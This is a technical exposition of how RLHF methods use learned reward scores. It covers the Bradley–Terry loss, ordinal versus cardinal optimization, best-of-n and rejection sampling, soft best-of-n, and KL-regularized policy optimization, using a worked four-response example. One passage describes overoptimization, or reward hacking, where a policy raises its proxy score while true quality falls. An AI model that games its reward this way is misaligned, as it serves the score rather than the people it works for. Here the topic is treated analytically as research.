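# Ordinal and cardinal use of learned rewards in policy optimization

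## What a learned reward score fixes and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT, is a family of methods for adjusting a language model to people's preferences. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to give answers numerical scores that fit those judgements. Finally, they optimize the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

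Reward scores are learned from choices between two answers, and a choice is much better evidence of which answer is better than of how much better it is. Policy optimization often adds, subtracts and averages these scores as if they were measurements. Methods that do this depend on the size of the gaps between scores, which the data support less well than the order. Other methods use only the order.

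A prompt x is the text a user submits, and a response y is the text the model returns. A policy is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y | x) is the probability of answering x with y. The base policy is the model before optimization. A reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final output layer with a small one that returns the score.

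### The Bradley–Terry loss

Annotators rarely write down scores. They see two responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. Getting from such marks to numbers takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

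Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) turns this into

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

is the logistic function. Only the difference of the two scores is left. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded preferences are most probable, which means minimizing, over all comparisons, the average of

−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response)).

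*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes training a reward model on preference pairs as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, about 0.05 when the preferred response leads by 3, and about 3.05 when it trails by 3. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model assigns to the other response being preferred, so it falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to about 0.05 at a gap of 3. Training therefore does little to determine the exact size of a gap that is already large and in the right direction.

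Suppose the base policy can give four responses to a prompt, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 6. In a second set of scores, D gets 3 instead of 6, and the order stays the same.

| Response | Base probability | Score (D at 6) | Score (D at 3) | Predicted chance that D beats it (D at 6) | Predicted chance that D beats it (D at 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
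| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| D | 0.1 | 6 | 3 | – | – |

The two versions differ in how often D should lose. Against A, it should lose about once in 400 comparisons if its score is 6, and about once in 21 if its score is 3. Suppose annotators compare D once with each of the others and prefer it all three times. That outcome is only about 1.6 times as probable if D's score is 6 as if it is 3. So three wins are enough to conclude that D is probably the best, but they give little evidence about the size of its lead.

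Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets typically hold only one comparison for any pair of responses, which isn't enough to estimate how often one would be preferred to the other. The reward model has to infer this by generalizing from similar prompts and responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that with enough data and a true reward that varies smoothly, the learned score differences converge to the true ones. Their bound also shows that this works badly for large score gaps, because a small error in an estimated win probability p becomes an error in the score gap that is larger by a factor of about 1/(p(1 − p)). The factor is 4 for evenly matched responses and about 400 at a gap of 6.

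### Three changes of score

One way to tell how much of a learned reward score comes from the data and how much is convention is to change the scores and check whether they still fit the data equally well.

The mildest change is a per-prompt offset, a constant added to all scores for one prompt. Scores of 10, 11, 12 and 16 predict exactly the same preferences as 0, 1, 2 and 6. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) fit the data equally well for any function f, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves for Bradley–Terry and for its extension to rankings of several responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that comparisons fix the scores of a set of items up to one common constant only if chains of comparisons connect the items. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain connects different prompts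 and each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. These offsets cause problems only when a method compares scores across prompts.

Rescaling multiplies all scores by a positive number. Combined with an offset, it gives a positive affine transformation. Doubling the scores in the example gives 0, 2, 4 and 12, which keeps the ratios between gaps but raises the predicted chance that B beats A from 73% to 88%. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore fixes the scale, though by convention, because the model assumes a particular amount of noise in human judgement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that if a reward model also learns how noisy each judgement is, scores and noise can grow together without changing any predicted preference, so the scale is no longer fixed. In their simulations, Sun and colleagues vary a parameter for annotator reliability from 0.5 to 10. It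 multiplies the true reward difference inside the logistic function, so for the same responses, a perfect Bradley–Terry fit to the most reliable annotators would return gaps twenty times as large as a perfect fit to the least reliable.

The most drastic change applies an increasing transformation, which is any function that never reverses the order of two scores. (A strictly increasing one also never creates ties.) Offsets and rescalings are special cases, and moving D from 6 to 3 while A, B and C stay put is another example. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the difference between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers the first to the second, and enough data would reveal the transformation because it generally changes the predicted preferences.

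How far to trust the gaps between reward scores then depends on how well the logistic curve describes annotators' mistakes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that annotators who never err reveal only the order of the options, while those who make logistic mistakes also reveal the size of reward differences, because they err more often when two options are close. The information about size comes entirely from the pattern of errors, and Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise would not provide it.

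Thurstone's 1927 model assumes normally distributed noise where Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise. If the noise in the comparison has standard deviation 1, true gaps of 1, 2 and 3 produce preferences of 84.1%, 97.7% and 99.87%. Converting these preferences to log-odds, as Bradley–Terry does, gives gaps of 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61. A gap three times as large therefore looks about four times as large. The inferred gaps are also not additive, since two gaps of 1.67 sum to 3.34, not 3.76. Few people would claim to know which curve describes annotators in the far tail, where the difference matters most.

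The order of the learned scores is more reliable than the gaps between them, and for a fairly wide class of errors one can show why. Suppose annotators prefer the better response with a probability that rises with the true gap but doesn't follow the logistic function. Suppose also that comparisons pair responses drawn independently from a fixed mixture, that there is plenty of data, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Under the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, each response's predicted average win rate against the mixture then equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the response's own score. A better response wins more often against every opponent, so its actual average is higher and its score must be higher too, even though the gaps between scores are wrong.

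The order of learned scores is safer to rely on than the gaps between them, but it can still be unreliable. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses people happened to compare. For the annotators just described, that distorts only the gaps. But if preferences run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, there is no true order to recover, and the fitted order can change with which responses were compared. The order can also be wrong in practice. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues trained five reward models on preferences simulated by a stronger reward model. On pairs of responses sampled from the policy they meant to optimize, these models picked the right winner only 59% to 66% of the time.

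Even correct log-odds may measure the wrong thing, because they reflect how consistently people prefer an improvement rather than how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements, one that removes an obvious spelling error and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly every annotator would approve of either, so the Bradley–Terry gaps would be about equal. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labelers how much they would pay for an improvement, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. Some of that advantage comes from training on the same quantity the test measured, but the result is still evidence that people can report a magnitude that their choices do not contain.

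### Ordinal and cardinal methods

Skalse and colleagues also offer a way to decide when such ambiguity matters. The data are good enough for a given use if every change to the reward that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the result of that use unchanged.

An optimization method is ordinal if its result for a prompt stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of that prompt's scores. It is cardinal if its result also depends on the size of score differences. A cardinal method can still be unaffected by adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores, by rescaling them, or by both.

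Choosing the highest-scoring of the four responses is ordinal, so D wins whether its score is 6 or 3. Averaging is cardinal because it also depends on the gaps between scores. A policy that always answers C has an average score of 2. A policy that answers A half the time and D half the time averages 3 when D scores 6 and 1.5 when D scores 3, so the better policy changes even though the ranking of the responses stays the same. Any policy that randomizes is a lottery over responses, and Skalse and colleagues recall von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that preferences between lotteries determine a utility function up to a positive affine transformation. Annotators ordinarily compare single responses rather than lotteries, so the gaps between learned scores depend on the assumed Bradley–Terry curve.

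The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the optimized policy π has moved from the base policy π₀. For one prompt, it is the sum over responses of π(y | x) log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]. In the example, the divergence is 0.92 for a policy that always answers A and 2.30 for one that always answers D, because D is less likely under the base policy. Many methods maximize the KL-regularized objective, which is expected reward minus a coefficient β times this divergence. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that the penalty guards against a policy that drifts away and exploits the reward model's weaknesses. Their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has the same main title as Lambert's book.

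Developers mostly use policy gradients to raise expected reward. The policy produces a response, and a small update makes that response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The advantage is also the weight on the update. In simple versions, it is the response's score minus a baseline, such as the average score for the prompt. If D scores 6, the average under the base policy is 1.3, so D's advantage is 4.7. If D scores 3, the average is 1.0 and D's advantage is 2.0.

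Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, occurs when further optimization raises the score but lowers the quality that the score stands in for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early systematic study, compared a proxy reward, the score being optimized, with a gold reward that represented true quality, as the policy moved away from its starting point. A proxy can rank two responses wrongly (an order error) or rank them correctly but get the gap between them wrong (a magnitude error). For example, a score of 6 for D is a magnitude error if D deserves a 3.

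### The order-consistency argument

If order is the better-supported part of a score, it may also be the only part anyone needs, as Sun and colleagues roughly argue. They reason that a reward model is meant to find good responses, much as a classifier is meant to get the label right and not to report exact probabilities. So they consider it enough to learn the true reward up to an increasing transformation, which may change the predicted preference probabilities but "won't affect optimization results". They call the required property order consistency, meaning that whenever one prompt–response pair has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher learned score.

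On this view, the Bradley–Terry loss is one option among several. Annotators' accuracy can be any increasing function of the true reward gap between two responses, and the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are special cases. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, using existing reward models in place of annotators. The classifiers generally performed better and were less affected by wrong labels, but Bradley–Terry performed better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

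The formal guarantee is narrower than the argument. It assumes that the learned ordering agrees with the noisy annotations more than 85% of the time, which no model can achieve when annotators err in 38% of cases, the upper end of the simulated range. Order consistency also covers pairs from different prompts, and comparisons within a prompt don't determine the order of those pairs, though Sun and colleagues do recommend collecting comparisons across prompts. Every run evaluated a reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses. This was a sensible choice, since training a separate policy for each of 12,000 settings would have been impractical. But picking the best response is an ordinal use of the rewards, so the experiments could not have shown any harm from errors in the gaps between rewards.

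The claim holds for some uses of a score and fails for others. Sun and colleagues make it for optimization by sampling and for contextual bandits, where a system sees a situation and picks one action. Liu and colleagues note that RLHF research often treats language models as contextual bandits too. The claim would nearly hold there if developers trained without limit and didn't penalize distance from the base policy, because the policy with the highest expected score puts all its probability on the top response. But developers do penalize that distance and stop training early, and both make the result depend on how much better the top response scores. *GOPO* (2026) describes a mismatch between ordinal supervision and cardinal policy optimization. Calling the supervision ordinal is slightly too strong, because the Bradley–Terry loss does fit the gaps between scores, but it is fair in that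 most datasets provide little evidence about the size of those gaps.

Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradients can make arbitrarily slow progress even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Such a model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Progress with policy gradients depends on the variance of the scores under the current policy, and the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to that variance raised to the power −1/3. In the example, the variance under the base policy is 3.01 with D at 6 and 1.00 with D at 3.

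They also tested this directly by shrinking the gaps between their gold reward's scores while preserving every ranking, then training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on the result. They put all the reward models on a common scale before training, so a difference in units cannot explain the results. The gold reward rose significantly more slowly under the compressed reward, which ranked every pair correctly, than under trained reward models that misranked more than a third of the pairs of outputs drawn from the policy. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of those flawed models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from flawed models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

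## Best-of-n and rejection sampling

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to use a reward model, draws n responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. It leaves the language model unchanged. Lambert notes that chat products that spend extra computation on an answer often use related techniques.

### The best-of-n distribution

Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the base policy scores no higher than response y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, the best draw scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two responses share a score, best-of-n therefore returns y with probability

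πₙ(y | x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. For the four responses A, B, C and D and n = 4, it gives the following.

| Response | Base probability | F | F⁴ | Probability under best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2401 | 0.2145 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6561 | 0.4160 |
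| D | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0000 | 0.3439 |

The calculation uses only the order of the responses, not their scores of 0, 1, 2 and 6. If g is a strictly increasing function, then g(r(x, z)) ≤ g(r(x, y)) exactly when r(x, z) ≤ r(x, y), so applying g to the rewards leaves F and F⁻ unchanged. For example, best-of-4 returns D with probability 0.344 whether D scores 6 or 3. The function g can also differ between prompts, so per-prompt offsets have no effect either. Best-of-n is therefore an ordinal method, and reward model errors that change the scores but not their order cannot change what it returns.

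The transformation must be strictly increasing. Suppose a developer clips all scores at 2, so that C and D tie, and breaks ties at random. Best-of-4 then returns D with probability 0.253.

Errors in the reward model's ranking do change which response best-of-n returns. If the model wrongly ranked A first, best-of-4 would return A 87% of the time instead of 2.6%, and drawing more candidates would raise the error rate further, which is how best-of-n can overoptimize.

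### Divergence and win rate

How far does best-of-n move from the base policy? The answer is neatest when scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. Write u = F(y) for the share of base-policy responses that y matches or beats. Under the base policy, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, it is the largest of n uniform draws, which has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so

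KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound for discrete responses, though many papers quoted it as exact for language models. In the example, the divergence is 0.587 and the formula gives 0.636. They differ because each response occupies an interval of u. A, for instance, covers 0 to 0.4. Best-of-n favors the top of that interval over the bottom, but both ends produce the same text, so this part of the shift does not appear in the output.

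The gap is small when n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, as with most long answers, but it can be large otherwise. As n grows in the example, best-of-n returns D almost every time, so the divergence levels off at log 10, about 2.30, while the formula keeps rising. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n ≈ 20 for prompts with predictable answers, such as a question about the capital of France.

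The bound depends only on the number of draws, so the divergence is at most 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1000, however extreme the scores are. The density nuⁿ⁻¹ also has the exponential form of a solution to the KL-regularized objective. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous scores the density and the solution coincide exactly when the score is the logarithm of u, up to a positive affine transformation.

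Without ties in reward, best-of-n beats a single response from the base policy with probability n/(n + 1). All n + 1 responses are drawn independently from the same policy, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the single response wins with probability 1/(n + 1). The win rate of best-of-n is therefore 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16.

Ties lower the win rate below n/(n + 1). If two of the n candidates and the opponent are all copies of D, the opponent has a one-third chance of winning under the symmetry argument, but it gets one half when a tie counts as half a win. So n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate for discrete responses, and the win rate in the example is 78.3%.

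This win rate always counts the response with the higher reward model score as the winner. Human judges sometimes prefer the lower-scoring response, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts how often. Best-of-4 selects the same responses whether D scores 6 or 3, but the predicted human win rate over the base policy is 71.9% if D scores 6 and 69.7% if D scores 3.

Whether best-of-n loses anything by ignoring magnitudes depends on the yardstick. Among all policies with a divergence of 0.587, the highest possible win rate (by the reward model's ranking) is 78.5%, barely above the 78.3% of best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues likewise found best-of-n close to the optimum in their examples. Average score tells a different story:

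| | D at 6 | D at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-4 | 3.11 | 2.08 |
| Best possible at the same divergence | 3.63 | 2.13 |

With D at 3, best-of-4 achieves about 95% of the possible gain over the base policy. With D at 6, it achieves about 78%, because a policy that took the size of D's lead into account would return D more often. This shortfall is a real loss if the score of 6 is accurate, but if the score overstates D's lead, best-of-4 avoids optimizing for that error.

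### Procedures called rejection sampling

In RLHF, "rejection sampling" usually means fine-tuning the model on the best of its own responses. The developer generates several responses to each prompt (successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more, according to Lambert), keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the model to imitate it. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) repeats this in rounds, each time sampling from the improved model.

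Applying an increasing transformation to any prompt's scores doesn't change the fine-tuning data, so this procedure is ordinal. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected distribution perfectly, the second round's F would equal the first round's F⁴. Two rounds of best-of-4 would then be equivalent to best-of-16, and D's probability would be 81%.

Dong and colleagues tested how well their method tolerates bad scores by adding random noise to the rewards, in some runs with a bias shared by all responses to a prompt. They compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. Their method, choosing among 32 responses per prompt, stayed stable, while PPO converged much more slowly and reached a lower true reward.

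The ordinal property explains only part of this result. A bias shared by all responses to a prompt cannot change which one ranks highest, but independent noise can. With independent noise, the more likely explanation is that a mistaken pick from 32 candidates is usually still a good response. The comparison also put PPO at some disadvantage, because it ran without the reward recentering that Dong and colleagues otherwise use to stabilize it.

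Small changes to the method can make the magnitudes of rewards matter again. Dong and colleagues, for example, include an option to subtract a KL penalty from each score before ranking. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability before training. Suppose β = 1, C scores 2, and training has raised D's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 while leaving C's at 0.2. D's penalty is log 5, about 1.6, and C's is zero. D still beats C if it scores 6, which the penalty reduces to 4.4, but loses if it scores 3, which becomes 1.4.

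#### Selection across prompts

Another variant pools the responses to all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Picking the best response per prompt yields one training example for every prompt. Picking the top five overall takes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scores 0.6.

That outcome depends on an arbitrary constant. Adding 0.25 to all of the fifth prompt's scores doesn't change any predicted preference within that prompt, but it would give the prompt two of the five places and leave the first prompt with none. Pooling is invariant to an increasing transformation only if the same one applies to every prompt. Dong and colleagues call comparisons across prompts "meaningless" for reward models trained on comparisons within prompts. They also point out that when comparisons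 across prompts make sense, pooling needs fewer samples because one response per prompt is enough.

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) generate a batch of translations, keep those that score above a numerical threshold, fine-tune on them, and then raise the threshold. Rewards ranged from 0 to 1, and every source sentence had the same thresholds, which included 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. With this method, even an increasing transformation applied to all prompts alike can change which translations are kept, unless the developer transforms the threshold in the same way.

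On one German–English benchmark, this raised the average reward from 70.9 for supervised training to 83.1 (on a scale of 0 to 100), and human raters also preferred the resulting translations to those of the supervised model. A common threshold is reasonable if a reward of 0.9 means roughly the same quality for every sentence, but Bradley–Terry training on comparisons within prompts doesn't ensure this. Right-or-wrong rewards avoid the problem because "correct" is a natural threshold. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) interprets filtering by correctness as maximizing the log-likelihood of success.

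Thresholds can also replace best-of-n when the model answers a user. Beirami and colleagues analyze rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches the threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 4, this procedure takes ten draws on average if D scores 6 and never stops if D scores 3.

The procedure becomes ordinal if the developer sets the threshold separately for each prompt, as a percentile of the base policy's scores. With continuous scores, accepting only the top quarter takes four draws on average and wins 87.5% of comparisons with the base policy, compared with 80% for best-of-4. But its divergence from the base policy is 1.39, and best-of-10 wins 90.9% at nearly the same divergence. For a given win rate, rewind-and-repeat therefore needs fewer draws on average than best-of-n but diverges further from the base policy.

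#### Statistical accept–reject sampling

In statistics, rejection sampling is an older technique for drawing from one distribution by filtering draws from another. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, apply it to language models. Their target is the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective, which gives each response a probability proportional to

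π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The tilted distribution gives each response a probability proportional to its base-policy probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's score. Rejection sampling draws a response from the base policy and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score available. A response with the top score is always accepted, and any other response is accepted less often the lower its score. The accepted responses follow the tilted distribution because the acceptance probability is proportional to exp(r/β).

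Rejection sampling uses only each score's distance from the top score, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect. The sizes of the gaps between scores do matter. With β = 1, D makes up 94% of accepted responses if it scores 6 but 43% if it scores 3, and the divergence from the base policy falls from 1.95 to 0.54.

The sensitivity is greatest for lopsided preferences, where the scores are least certain. Liu, Zhao and colleagues score a response by converting a model's predicted probability that it beats a baseline response to log-odds. With β at 0.5, their normal setting, a response with a predicted 99% chance of beating the baseline passes about a hundredth as often as one with a 99.9% chance.

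As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring response passes, and the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n selection. Liu, Zhao and colleagues object that such selection "trusts the reward model too much without any regularization". The objection is fair with respect to the ranking, but using a finite number of candidates is itself a form of regularization. With the 64 candidates they draw per prompt, the divergence of best-of-n cannot exceed 3.17. Accept–reject sampling has no such limit that holds for all scores, and it relies on the reward model for the gaps between scores as well as their order.

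### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n lies between best-of-n and accept–reject sampling. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as follows. The system draws n candidates from the base policy as before, but then picks one at random, choosing candidate i with probability

exp(rᵢ/λ) / [exp(r₁/λ) + … + exp(rₙ/λ)].

The temperature λ controls how strongly selection favors high-scoring candidates. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, which always selects the top candidate. As λ grows without limit, all candidates become equally likely to be selected and the output follows the base policy. Between these limits, a developer can adjust the trade-off between score and divergence continuously, which is not possible by changing n because n must be a whole number.

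The drawback is that magnitudes matter again. If the four candidates are A, B, C and D and λ = 1, the method picks D 97% of the time when D scores 6 and 64% when D scores 3. A per-prompt offset still cancels, since it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature. The table gives D's overall probability, averaged over all possible sets of candidates.

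| Method | D at 6 | D at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Soft best-of-4, λ = 1 | 33.7% | 25.2% |
| Accept–reject sampling, β = 1 | 93.7% | 42.7% |

A small n limits how much harm an inflated score can do. Four draws include D only 34.4% of the time, so soft best-of-4 cannot return D more often than that, however high D's score is. This limit rises as n grows, and for λ = β the second row of the table approaches the third.

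*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves how quickly this happens. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

log(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of exp(r/λ) under the base policy divided by the square of its mean. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no faster rate is possible in general. The speed depends on the gaps too. In the example, V is 7.8 with D at 6 and 1.4 with D at 3, so guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 takes about 780 candidates in one case and about 140 in the other.

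Low temperatures make convergence much slower. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the divergence by about 0.27/n at λ = 1 but only by about 5,500/n at λ = 0.1. Near the ordinary best-of-n limit, the bound is too loose to be of much use at realistic values of n. This is expected because the tilted distribution at a very low temperature nearly always returns the best possible response, which n draws may not include.

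Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that, for any n, the divergence of soft best-of-n from the base policy is also no greater than that of its target, the tilted distribution. In the example, this caps the divergence at 1.95 when D is 6 and at 0.54 when D is 3.

An earlier bound by Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, uses only n, the temperature λ and the range of the scores. As n grows, it approaches the range divided by λ, which is 6 when D is 6, because it doesn't depend on how likely the high-scoring responses were to begin with. Aminian and colleagues also found that with a weak reward model, soft selection lost less quality at large n than ordinary best-of-n did. Using the gaps between scores can therefore be safer when it also means picking the top-ranked response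 less often.

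## Expected-reward reinforcement learning

Accept–reject sampling filters the base policy's responses so that the accepted ones follow the tilted distribution. Expected-reward reinforcement learning instead trains the model toward that distribution by repeatedly updating it to increase the KL-regularized objective. Both the optimum and the path training takes toward it depend on the gaps between scores.

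### The exponential-tilting solution

For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)],

where both sums run over all responses. The probabilities must sum to 1, a constraint that the derivation in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) handles with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

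log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] = (r(x, y) − λ − β)/β.

Since λ and β are the same for every response to the prompt, they only affect the normalization, and the solution is the tilted distribution,

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reaches the same result by rearranging the objective into

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

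The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. Every other policy therefore falls short of the maximum by β times its divergence from π*.

For the four responses and β = 1, the solution is as follows.

| Response | Base policy | Optimum, D at 6 | Optimum, D at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| B | 30% | 1.9% | 17.3% |
| C | 20% | 3.4% | 31.4% |
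| D | 10% | 93.7% | 42.7% |

D's probabilities match those under accept–reject sampling. The scores have the same order in both cases, but C becomes less likely than under the base policy when D scores 6 and more likely when D scores 3. If D scores 6, a policy that always answers D is nearly optimal, with an objective of 3.70 against a maximum of 3.76. If D scores 3, the same policy achieves only 0.70, which is worse than the base policy's 1.00.

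Taking the ratio of two responses' probabilities cancels Z and gives

log[π*(y₁ | x)/π*(y₂ | x)] = log[π₀(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β.

A score difference thus becomes a change in log-odds. Under the base policy, the odds of D against C are 1 to 2. At β = 1, a lead of 4 points multiplies them by about 55, to 27 to 1, while a lead of 1 point multiplies them by 2.7, to 1.4 to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. At β = 1, the evidence for D over C equals the Bradley–Terry odds that an annotator prefers D to C. A smaller β raises those odds to the power 1/β, so an error in a score gap is multiplied by 1/β in the policy's log-odds.

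For a fixed β, two sets of scores have the same optimum only if they differ by a per-prompt offset, which Z absorbs. Any other increasing transformation changes the optimum and therefore the attitude to risk it implies.

### Reward scale and β

The solution depends on the scores only through r/β, so multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) likewise notes that β "can be absorbed into r". A value of β therefore has meaning only relative to the units of the scores, which Bradley–Terry training sets by convention.

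The spread of scores can differ substantially between reward models. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, using β = 0.05 throughout. On their validation data, scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 for a reward model with 2.8 billion parameters and 1.9 for one with 6.9 billion. In terms of spread alone, switching from the smaller model to the larger one was like lowering β from 0.05 to about 0.036.

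A developer can correct a common scale factor by retuning β, but can't correct an error in a single gap this way. Suppose D deserves a 3 and the reward model gives it a 6. Raising β from 1 to about 2.7 brings D's probability back to 43%, but it also shrinks the correct gaps among the other responses, so A gets 18% instead of 9% and C gets 19% instead of 31%.

The effect of D's score nearly disappears when β is very small:

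| β | Probability of D, D at 6 | Probability of D, D at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.3% | 23.8% |
| 1 | 93.7% | 42.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 74.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With β = 0, the objective is the average score, and the optimum is again ordinal because, barring ties, it always gives the top response. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then does not refer to the base model. The policy can therefore lose abilities it had before training.

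When β is positive, reward magnitudes matter because a ranking identifies the best response but does not determine how far the policy should diverge from the base policy to favor it.

Even at the β of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used, the optimum can depend on the size of reward differences as well as their order. A lead of one point multiplies a response's odds by about 485 million, but a high-scoring long response can easily be more than 485 million times less likely under the base policy than a mediocre short one. Developers also usually stop well before the policy reaches the optimum, so what happens during training matters at least as much as the optimum itself.

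### Gradients before the optimum

Consider a policy with a separate adjustable logit for each response, the logit being the number that a softmax function converts into a probability. Without a KL penalty, each logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show. The penalty has no gradient at the base policy, so these are also the initial rates with a penalty:

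| Response | Initial rate, D at 6 | Initial rate, D at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.52 | −0.40 |
| B | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| C | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| D | +0.47 | +0.20 |

If D scores 6, its logit rises more than three times as fast as C's. If D scores 3, the two logits rise equally fast, because C's advantage is half of D's but C is sampled twice as often. If D scores 16, the average score is 2.3, which is above C's score, so C's logit falls. Changing one response's score can therefore reverse the direction in which training moves another response's logit, even when the ranking stays the same.

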